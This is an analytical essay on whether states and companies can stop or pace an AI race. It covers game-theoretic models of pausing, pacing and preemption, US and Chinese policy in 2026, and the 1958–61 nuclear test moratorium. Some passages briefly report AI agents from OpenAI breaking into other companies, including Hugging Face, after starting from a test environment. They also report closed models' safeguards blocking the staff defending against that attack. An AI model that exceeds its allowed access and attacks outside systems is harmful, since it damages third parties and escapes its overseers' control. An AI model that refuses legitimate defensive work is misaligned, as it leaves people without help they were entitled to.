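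Small penalties could sometimes be enough to deter racing. Two equal states at C = 1 gain only 0.07 by racing alone, so a slightly larger expected loss from sanctions or sabotage would make a joint pause stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are wary of threatening sabotage. If AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks, states would have to threaten missile strikes instead, and a state might strike because it wrongly believed that a rival was close to success. They are unsure whether such threats or an open race would carry the higher risk of nuclear war.

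### Countries that disagree about the danger

RAND and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* both model two states that have the same view of the danger. Both expect different beliefs to change the outcome, but neither models them. The thresholds still give a first answer, because each state compares its own estimate of C with its own thresholds. The table shows the result for equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, if each knows what the other believes.

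| | B believes C = 1 | B believes C = 2 | B believes C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believes C = 1 | Both race | Both race | A races, B pauses |
| A believes C = 2 | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| A believes C = 10 | A pauses, B races | Both pause | Both pause |

A moderately worried state races if its rival is unworried, so the less worried state can set the outcome for both. But a very worried state can also lead a moderately worried one to pause. If the moderately worried state, B, is sure that the very worried state, A, believes C is 10, then B knows A will pause whatever happens. B no longer has to fear being left behind, and no promise or treaty is necessary.

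States can also agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree on how likely it is. If a state puts the risk at 15%, C must reach 1.6 before it joins a pause and 8.9 before it pauses alone. If it puts the risk at 5%, those thresholds rise to 6.8 and 32. A state with the lower estimate will look reckless to its rival even if it considers extinction just as bad.

States can't easily observe each other's beliefs, which can prevent a joint pause that both want. Suppose both states believe C is 2, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is unworried and will race regardless. Each can then be at most 70% sure that the other will pause. At that level of C, each needs to be 79% sure, so both race.

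A state cannot prove that it fears AI just by saying so, because in the payoff table it does better when its rival pauses, whatever it does itself. Even a state that planned to race would therefore gain by persuading its rival that AI is too dangerous. Shared evidence that the rival can check is more convincing. So is a sacrifice such as slowing down first, though the state that makes it loses out if the rival was not worried. Later evidence on American and Chinese policies can help to show what the two governments actually believe.

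### More countries and divided governments

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* limits the race to two states because computing power and talent are concentrated. A joint pause is harder to sustain with more states, as each has to trust all the others. Suppose a state still had to be 79% sure that every rival would pause, and that each rival was independently 90% likely to do so. The state could then pause with two rivals, since the chance that both would pause is 81%, but not with three, since the chance falls to 73%.

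The people who make a government's decisions may have different interests from the country as a whole. A governing party that faces an election within four years may care more about visible economic gains than about a possible later catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power suggests another conflict of interest. The people who would control a superintelligence may gain more from winning than other citizens would, so they may race even when most of the country would be better off stopping.

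The paper's most restrictive assumption is that each state chooses only once. In a real race, the leading state can pause, watch its rival approach and start again. The paper predicts that pausing in such a race would make sense until further safety work became worth less than getting ahead of the rival. The best time to resume would depend on how quickly safety research advances and how quickly the rival catches up.

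## How a leader should time its stop while a rival catches up

When each country can see the other's progress and change its own speed, restraint by one may lead the other to hold back too, which can't happen in a one-move game.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that develop ever more capable AI. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). The safe level of capability also rises, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the safe level rises as much in a year as a company at full speed advances in six months.

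There is no danger while both companies are at or below the safe level. Above that level, the hazard depends only on how far the more capable company exceeds it, so the follower's systems add nothing. After a pause, existing systems stay dangerous until the safe level rises to match them. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits.

Until then, a company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Each year, full-speed progress by the company adds α to its profit, and full-speed progress by its rival subtracts β. If both race, each company's profit grows by α − β a year, which the model assumes is positive.

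In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader, which adds no danger while it is behind. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety, then waits until either safety or the follower catches up. If safety catches up first, the leader moves with it at speed g while the follower closes the gap. If the follower catches up first, both pause until safety reaches them. Once both companies are level with safety, they advance together at speed g, without danger.

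The leader may choose a distance of zero and wait immediately. If the danger is mild just above the safe level and grows gradually, the leader may do better by running ahead briefly before it waits. If safety is too far behind, the leader never waits, because waiting would mean years of danger and lost growth.

### How much danger makes pacing worthwhile

The trade-off is clearest if the hazard is the same everywhere above the safe level, at λ a year. Suppose both companies start level with safety and discount future profits at a yearly rate r. The value of each company, in years of its current profit, is

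1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, and 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race.

Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the growth the companies give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and joint progress would raise profits by 10% a year, pacing is better once the hazard reaches 5% a year.

This is not yet the condition for an equilibrium, because neither company can choose a joint outcome alone. Suppose the leader is level with safety and its rival will race no matter what. By slowing to speed g, the leader avoids the hazard but loses (1 − g)α of its profit growth, so it slows down only if λ is above (1 − g)α. If the rival also slowed down, the leader would regain (1 − g)β, because the rival's progress would erode its profits less.

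Fudenberg and Koh show that lasting joint pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), because either company could do better by racing. It would face the same danger as in a joint race and earn at least as much. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

The table uses invented values of 30% for α, 20% for β, 15% for r and 0.5 for g. These values give cutoffs of 5% and 15%.

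| Yearly hazard above the safe level | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 years' profit | 14.3 | Racing |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4.0 | Pacing |

At 10%, the companies face a situation much like a stag hunt. They can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing, and the threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium. If the companies' profits differ, the threat works only if both do better by pacing than by racing, now and at every later stage, so whether pacing lasts depends on the company that gains least from it.

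A 15% risk of catastrophe over 18 months corresponds to a hazard of about 11% a year, which falls in the middle situation. The AI Futures Project's 75% corresponds to about 92% a year, far above the upper cutoff. But the cutoffs rise in proportion to α and β, so a country that expects enormous gains from AI could still choose to race. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their profits, and would be more willing to pace if they took the harm to society into account, as a government might.

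Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. But nobody can change g in this model. In Gan's simulations, a leader that pauses can move its research compute into safety, which would give it another reason to stop.

### When to let the rival catch up

Under the pacing strategy, the leader knowingly gives up its lead. In the example with a 10% hazard, suppose the leader is level with safety and six months ahead of the follower. If it races forever, it is worth 6.7 years of its current profit. If it slows to speed g, the follower draws level after a year. If both then pace, the leader is worth 9.1 years of its current profit, so it should let the follower catch up.

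If the follower keeps racing after it catches up, the leader has to resume racing without its lead, and its position is worth only 6.4, less than if it had never slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar loss in their own example, where a failed slowdown leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off.

The leader loses much less from a failed attempt than it gains from a successful one. With these numbers, it should slow down if it sees at least an 11% chance that the follower will pace once it catches up. If the leader were sure of this, it would give up a lead of as much as 2.7 years.

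Waiting is less attractive if the leader is already beyond the safe level, since the danger continues throughout the wait. With a 10% hazard, two tied companies should pause if safety will catch up to them within about 3.2 years. A leader six months ahead should wait at most 2.3 years, and one a year ahead at most 1.6 years, because the longer its lead, the more it loses when the follower catches up. So a leader that intends to stop should do so before it gets far beyond the safe level, or stopping may no longer be in its interest.

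A longer wait is worth accepting when the hazard is higher, even though waiting also becomes more dangerous. At a hazard of 20% a year, two evenly matched companies should wait up to 5.2 years, because racing would expose them to the same hazard for much longer.

In this model, neither company copies the other, and both have the same top speed. A real follower might be slower and take longer to catch up. If its top speed were below g, the leader could advance at the same speed as safety and never lose its lead.

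### Progress that the rival can't see

Pacing depends on each side noticing when the other speeds up. In another version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys an AI system, after a lag of L years. The system earns money or creates danger only once it is deployed. A company that secretly races for L years gains a lead of L(1 − g), and its rival can't undo that lead by racing in response. If the lag is six months and g is 0.5, the secret racer gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress.

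Applying their formula to the same example gives the longest lag at which joint pacing can still last.

| Yearly hazard above the safe level | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

With these numbers, a lag of a few months matters only if pacing would be barely worthwhile without the lag. Hidden progress is a greater threat when the rivalry is fiercer. If α were 100% and β 90%, joint progress would still raise profits by 10% a year, but the longest lag at a 10% hazard would fall from 5.8 years to just under one year.

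Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, where each team moves only once, knowing more about rivals made teams less careful. Seeing a rival's progress helps more when there is still time to respond.

The assumption that internal models are harmless until deployment is doubtful, because the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in 2026 started from a test environment. If models can be dangerous before deployment, a secret race starts adding danger while it is still hidden from everyone else.

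*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each stop only once, permanently. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading company is, and it disappears only when both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where the hazard equals the proportional growth in profit that a company would get from advancing while an equally advanced rival stood still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too.

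Competition can still lead two companies to go further than either would alone. With one set of the paper's numbers, a company whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 units of progress, while two active rivals might go as far as 3.5.

If news of a stop arrives late, the company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, both companies may keep racing until a catastrophe, which is certain to happen eventually if neither stops. If the news is fast and profits meet some further conditions, both always stop, though on average they overshoot in proportion to the delay. But each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

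Faster monitoring therefore shortens the time that the first company to stop is exposed, but it also reduces what a company loses by waiting for the other to stop first. When the companies only partly trust each other to stop at all, somewhat faster monitoring can make them less willing to stop at the same time, though much faster monitoring makes them willing again. A reversible pause should reduce the fear of going first, since a country can start again if its rival doesn't follow.

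### The "suicide region"

Near the end of a race, there may be no time to respond. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, considers two countries that could each deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the deploying country wins a prize of V. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss of D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

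πV − (1 − π)D − I for the country that deploys, and −(1 − π)D for the other.

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being safe, the prize is 100, a catastrophe costs each country 200, and deployment costs 10. A country that deploys expects −60, and one that lets its rival deploy expects −100. So it deploys, though both would be better off at 0 if neither did. The same happens for any prize between 20 and 220, a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". If a catastrophe costs 400, the region widens to between 20 and 420, because only the prize needed to make deployment a good bet rises, not the prize needed to start the race.

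This result depends on assuming that if one country waits, the other deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Tan says this assumption distinguishes the model from RAND's, in which countries choose whether to accelerate before a race begins. Tan's model assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival is accelerating.

If waiting might prevent or postpone the rival's deployment, the catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a worse one makes a country more willing to wait. Suppose the rival deploys with probability p when the first country waits, and both countries get 0 if nobody deploys. Waiting is then worth −100p in the example, so the country should deploy only if p is above 60%. If the catastrophe is worth −400, deploying is worth −160 and waiting is worth −200p, so p must be above 80%.

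In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends only on the leader's capability, so the leader's pause reduces it and gives the rival a chance to respond. The follower is in a position closer to that of Tan's countries. It races because its pause would leave the hazard unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh's companies also earn profits throughout and have no finishing line, whereas Tan's game ends when the winner takes everything.

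The papers therefore differ on what an alarming but limited accident would do. Tan expects little effect, since a higher estimate of D doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. In Fudenberg and Koh's account, a higher estimate of the hazard could make pacing possible for companies or rule out permanent racing. Their account seems more relevant while progress is gradual and visible. Tan's applies better if one deployment would settle the race and each country believes its rival is about to make it. Tan also expects monitoring to calm the early stages, when it can show that neither side is close, but to set off a sprint once a country learns that its rival is nearly ready.

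Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to deploy first. In the original example, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize for both countries to wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. A country that expected to win might not agree to a split that close to even.

### The saviour's trap

A country may race because it thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap". If the country's system is safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, the fear of a rival's catastrophe adds

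D × (π₁ − π₂)

to the advantage of deploying first.

Suppose the country in the example thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. The lower risk of catastrophe adds 20 to the advantage of deploying over letting the rival deploy, and the higher chance of winning the prize adds another 10, so the advantage rises from 40 to 70. The country would deploy even if AGI had no other value, because a 40% chance of catastrophe is better than a 50% chance. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more eager it is to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

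Each country can believe it is the more careful one, but at most one can be right. By the same formula, a country that considered its rival more careful would have a reason to let the rival lead. The argument again assumes the rival will deploy if the country waits. If restraint had a reasonable chance of stopping the rival, a country that feared a catastrophe would have more reason to wait.

### Offering the follower a deal in time

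A leader can also try to end the race by persuading the follower to stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses a bargain in which the follower gives up research and the leader shares older discoveries in return. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one earlier discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to pursuing their own interests, which can mean a race. The follower saves the cost of research, and the world avoids the accidents that the follower's research would have caused, but the leader's research continues and is still dangerous.

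When the stakes of winning are high and smaller discoveries are moderately valuable, whether the bargain works can depend on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works if the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader shares nothing because it no longer considers the follower enough of a threat. A leader that waits until it is far ahead may therefore no longer have enough reason to keep such a deal.

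Paying the follower to stop can fail even when sharing technology with it would work. If the leader only pays, its lead grows until the follower can no longer threaten to race. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and a follower that foresees this won't stop. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to return to the race if the leader breaks its promise.

The bargain can sometimes work without full monitoring. Stafford and Trager find cases in which the follower gains nothing from secret research, for instance because the decisive breakthrough is far away or because accidents are likely and harmful. In other cases secret research benefits the follower, and a leader that expects this won't share its discoveries.

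## What the United States, China and other states want

Whether a leader and a follower can reach a deal depends on what each wants. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments wanted different things from AI, and most other countries had little influence over either government.

Officials can disagree about every benefit and drawback of stopping AI development. Those who think a catastrophe is unlikely see little benefit in stopping, and those who expect AI to determine which countries have the most military power see a great deal to lose.

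A country's place in the race affects what it wants, even if all countries agree about everything else. In the earlier invented example, a country that stops alone loses and its rival gains. A third country with no prospect of winning gains 4 from the added safety and has no position to lose. It should welcome the stop unless it would lose more than 4 by waiting longer for better AI.

The United States government also faces domestic pressure. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties showed opposition to unlimited growth in data centres, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). President Trump responded by urging communities to make the companies pay but not to turn them away.

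### The American refusal to slow down

The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

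Officials still held this view in September, when the heads of several leading companies asked for a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they create, but also thought staying ahead was important. Both remarks appear in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

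Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Two days later, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the country's guardrail was the Department of Justice.

Sacks's figure of six to nine months is a thin margin for a country that must never fall behind, but the country could also spend that time on safety. Diffusion would lengthen that time, and most safety rules legislatures have considered would use up only days of it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. On that view, the United States could regulate without first getting China to agree. Johnson's objection is much stronger against a halt of a year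 or more.

The administration has intervened more than its speeches suggest. In June, the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). This interrupted the use of AI rather than its development, but it shows that the administration will override leading companies when it sees a reason.

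The administration has also been softer on China than "every month counts" implies. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that Trump kept controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's less advanced H200. He had not imposed sanctions on Chinese companies that distilled American models, or taken harsher steps against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. China could retaliate by restricting the rare earths that go into missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on Chinese components.

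In November the Commerce Department restricted the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, though he added that China would then make its own. If the US government put the AI race above everything else, it would probably have taken these steps sooner.

Some American politicians want a stop. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called on Congress in late November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay on the loss of human control by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. But in September, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had judged in Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that Congress was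 unlikely to act in time.

### Amodei's two aims

The most prominent call for AI companies to advance more slowly for the sake of safety is "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed similar views. Amodei suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies to check that they comply, and set out a graded list of possible international agreements.

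The same essay urges democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". According to NDTV, Amodei wants the United States to avoid selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. Trump attacked the essay, but the two men agree that China must not catch up.

Up to a point, a country can both slow its AI development and keep its lead, because a larger lead allows a longer slowdown and the controls hold the rival back in the meantime. But in Gan's models, a year at half speed shortens the time the rival needs to catch up by more than the controls lengthen it.

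A government that took the goal of a lead "as large as possible" literally could never slow down. If it instead set a minimum lead, perhaps the time it would need to detect and respond to a military threat, it could use any lead beyond that to work on safety.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, is close to this second position. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Katzke and Futerman raise the same difficulty about any technology that is expected to give decisive power.

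The two aims conflict most sharply when the United States wants China to slow down too. A joint stop would keep China in second place for as long as it lasts. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it behind permanently. A bigger American lead lets the United States slow down alone for longer, but it also gives China less reason to join.

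In return, the United States could offer China looser chip controls, which Roytburg reports were among Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September. Loosening them would shrink the American lead, so Amodei would have to give up some of his second aim to get more of the first. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

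Amodei's tone may also make a deal harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci objects to his use of "authoritarian", "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He would rather start from what both sides stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms talks. The study did not cover political leaders, who may tolerate hostile language if the deal is good enough.

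### China's objection to a slowdown

China's foreign ministry rejected the companies' call on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI, and urged all parties to develop the technology openly and inclusively.

Several commentators Qi interviewed were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, but he predicted that no company would actually slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

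These are the views of trade and telecoms specialists in a state newspaper, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think. Ma's prediction was partly wrong when he made it, because OpenAI had already paused some training in the summer. A week after Ma's prediction, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would again.

The hostility may be a response to the tighter controls on chips and distillation that Amodei's proposal also included, which would slow Chinese laboratories whether or not their government agreed. To Beijing, the essay could easily look like a plan for both countries to slow down while the United States kept its lead. An American slowdown without new controls might have met a friendlier response, because it would give China some extra safety and a better chance of taking the lead without requiring it to give anything up.

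Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the ministry's reply probably reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position. He expects it may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The Guardian reports that China's spy chief has warned of a threat from AI to Communist Party rule. A party that saw AI as a threat to its power would have reason to restrict it, whatever it thought about human extinction. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's academy, told Global Times that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies had to coordinate.

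Xi has gone further than his foreign ministry. Standing beside Trump at the White House on 24 September, he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Taken literally, that would require a country to halt any system it could not be sure of controlling. But Xi proposed no test of whether a system is under control. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio had told the Security Council the day before that AI must "demonstrably" remain under control, which would require developers to prove it. Without such a requirement, a government can endorse human control and let its laboratories continue at full speed.

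Trump claimed that same day that China also wanted to leave AI alone. Xi's words suggest otherwise, though Roytburg points out that the contrast also let Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

### Superintelligence or wider use

Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing towards superintelligence, and much of what its companies do fits that view. Most of them release their best models openly, which makes the models popular abroad but hard to earn money from. A company seeking a decisive lead would be more likely to keep its best work to itself. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi similarly describe China as competing on cost, openness and distribution while the United States leads in capability.

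Chip purchases may reveal more about the Chinese government's priorities. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under an American licence, but Chinese companies have ordered few of them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. NDTV similarly reports that Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own industry. A government might accept slower progress now to build a domestic industry if it expected AI to matter for decades, but it would want every good chip it could get if it expected superintelligence within a year or two.

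Other evidence fits this view less well. Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad, so they may have less need for the H200. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American rule restricting such rentals. A domestic chip industry would also help China in a long race.

China's armed forces have their own reasons to develop AI quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. That doesn't require superintelligence, but it makes the government less likely to treat AI as only an industrial technology.

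If Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, it probably sees less danger in continuing than Amodei does, and less to gain from finishing first. It would then have little reason to stop, but also little reason to speed up unless, as Rendall and colleagues warn, the United States appeared to be racing.

### Countries outside the race

Most other governments can't build frontier AI, but some have data centres that others need. Southeast Asian countries earn money by hosting American chips that Chinese companies rent. The United States needs their help to enforce its new restrictions, and NDTV notes that Trump alienated many of them with the previous year's trade war.

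Thailand, for example, faces conflicting incentives. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 there on banned chips. In November, Thailand signed a trade agreement with the United States, but the two governments have yet to settle the details. Cooperating with the United States on chips could help a host country in such negotiations, but the country would lose Chinese customers.

Countries that want data centres can play the United States and China against each other. When the Chinese company Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, American officials rushed to prepare a counteroffer. Trump later announced that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would undermine such offers. If he follows through, Huawei may face less competition, and more countries could come to depend on Chinese chips.

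The same policy would make it harder for American laboratories to move to less cooperative states during a domestic stop, the danger that Bostrom raised. A government would need large numbers of advanced chips to attract the displaced researchers, and most of these chips come from companies under American export rules. Chinese chips would be the main alternative, but if Bessent is right about how far behind they are, a laboratory using them would lose much of its speed. Data centres already operating abroad are a bigger concern, because researchers could start using them at once. A stop that covered only work on American soil would leave those data centres available.

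Countries with neither chips nor AI laboratories are still exposed to what the leading countries decide. A loss of control over AI would harm them too, and the 18-day shutdown in June showed that Washington can cut off users everywhere. These countries have a reason to favour a stop, since they have no lead to lose, but they also have the most to gain from cheap access to AI, and many fear that safety rules would keep it from them.

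At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister called human judgment and control over AI the top priority. Pakistan also warned that safety measures must not become a way of denying countries technology. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries. No major Western democracy belongs to it. Roytburg describes the organization as an offer to developing countries to share AI that a few American companies might otherwise dominate.

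Open models give these countries another reason to be wary of restrictions. Clement Delangue, the French head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told the Council about that summer's attack on his company by OpenAI's agents. When his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese one. He considers the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. Stronger open models would also help attackers, but a government that can't build its own defences may think the risk is worth taking.

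A stop that included wide access to existing systems would address some of these fears. If the leaders also restricted current models and chips, poorer countries would bear much of the harm from a decision they had no part in.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in September while their leaders were still publicly disagreeing about them. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. Zhang's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Chinese state media report, called the exchanges candid and constructive. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, although NDTV mentions an earlier one under the Biden administration.

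After the Washington summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American statement calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's term, but the Chinese text did not use it.

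On 10 November, Bessent said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips.

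Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Xi repeated that AI must remain under human control and called for closer coordination on its safety risks. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

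Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because superintelligence "may be too super", but he gave no details or date. This was a clear change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI alone. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, however, he had again opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. He may see no contradiction, since a deal between two presidents would leave him more power than a global body would. KJZZ concluded that the trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

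The announced results of the November exchange therefore came from the summit, and none of them limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said explicitly that competition would continue, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could still bring the two countries' estimates of the danger closer together, if officials in both see the same failures and trust the same tests. That would remove one reason for different stopping rules, but China would still have to accept second place in any joint stop.

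The talks also depend on the wider relationship between the two governments. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the leaders' next chance to define the guardrails is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

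## What rivals did when someone held back

A government's statements about slowing down may not match what it would do if a rival stopped. There are few recorded cases of actual restraint. They include decisions to hold back on nuclear tests, biological weapons and genetic engineering during the Cold War, and a few brief interruptions at American AI companies in 2026.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

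On 27 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally suspend nuclear tests, but it reserved the right to resume if others continued. The United States and Britain kept testing through the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed on 30 September.

The Soviet halt in testing still changed the American position. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, more American tests would now look immoral to much of the world, but the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission thought a halt would damage national security. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles dismissed the Soviet announcement as propaganda, yet he feared that the United States would lose its friends and allies if it didn't respond. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to halt tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Experts from both sides had finished a report on detecting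 tests only the day before (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

Britain did not want to stop testing nuclear weapons until it had a sufficient arsenal of its own. Congress therefore changed the law so that the United States could share more weapons information with Britain. This resembles the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, in which one country shares technology in return for another's restraint, although Britain was an ally, not a rival.

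The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all ran extra nuclear tests in autumn 1958, before their testing moratorium began. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad, but underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. Experts thought that 170 monitoring posts would detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. American tests in late 1958 suggested that the limit was 20 kilotons, a finding that Burr and Montford call erroneous. The three governments never agreed on inspections, and some American officials came to suspect secret Soviet tests, but the moratorium still lasted 34 months, from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

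The Soviet Union openly ended the moratorium on nuclear testing. It announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume tests, and had tested three weapons by 5 September, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. The United States and the Soviet Union held more than 200 tests of all kinds in 1961 and 1962. In the six years to 1958, those two countries and Britain had held 231 atmospheric tests.

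Burr and Montford point to pressure from the Soviet military and the crisis over West Berlin as reasons for the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing. In a justification quoted in Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023), the Soviet government acknowledged the harm from fallout but put national defence first. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, said the United States was ahead in weapons development and the Soviet Union could not let it keep that advantage. He had reason to make the decision look defensive, but Salib expects China to object to a permanent AI pacing deal on the same grounds.

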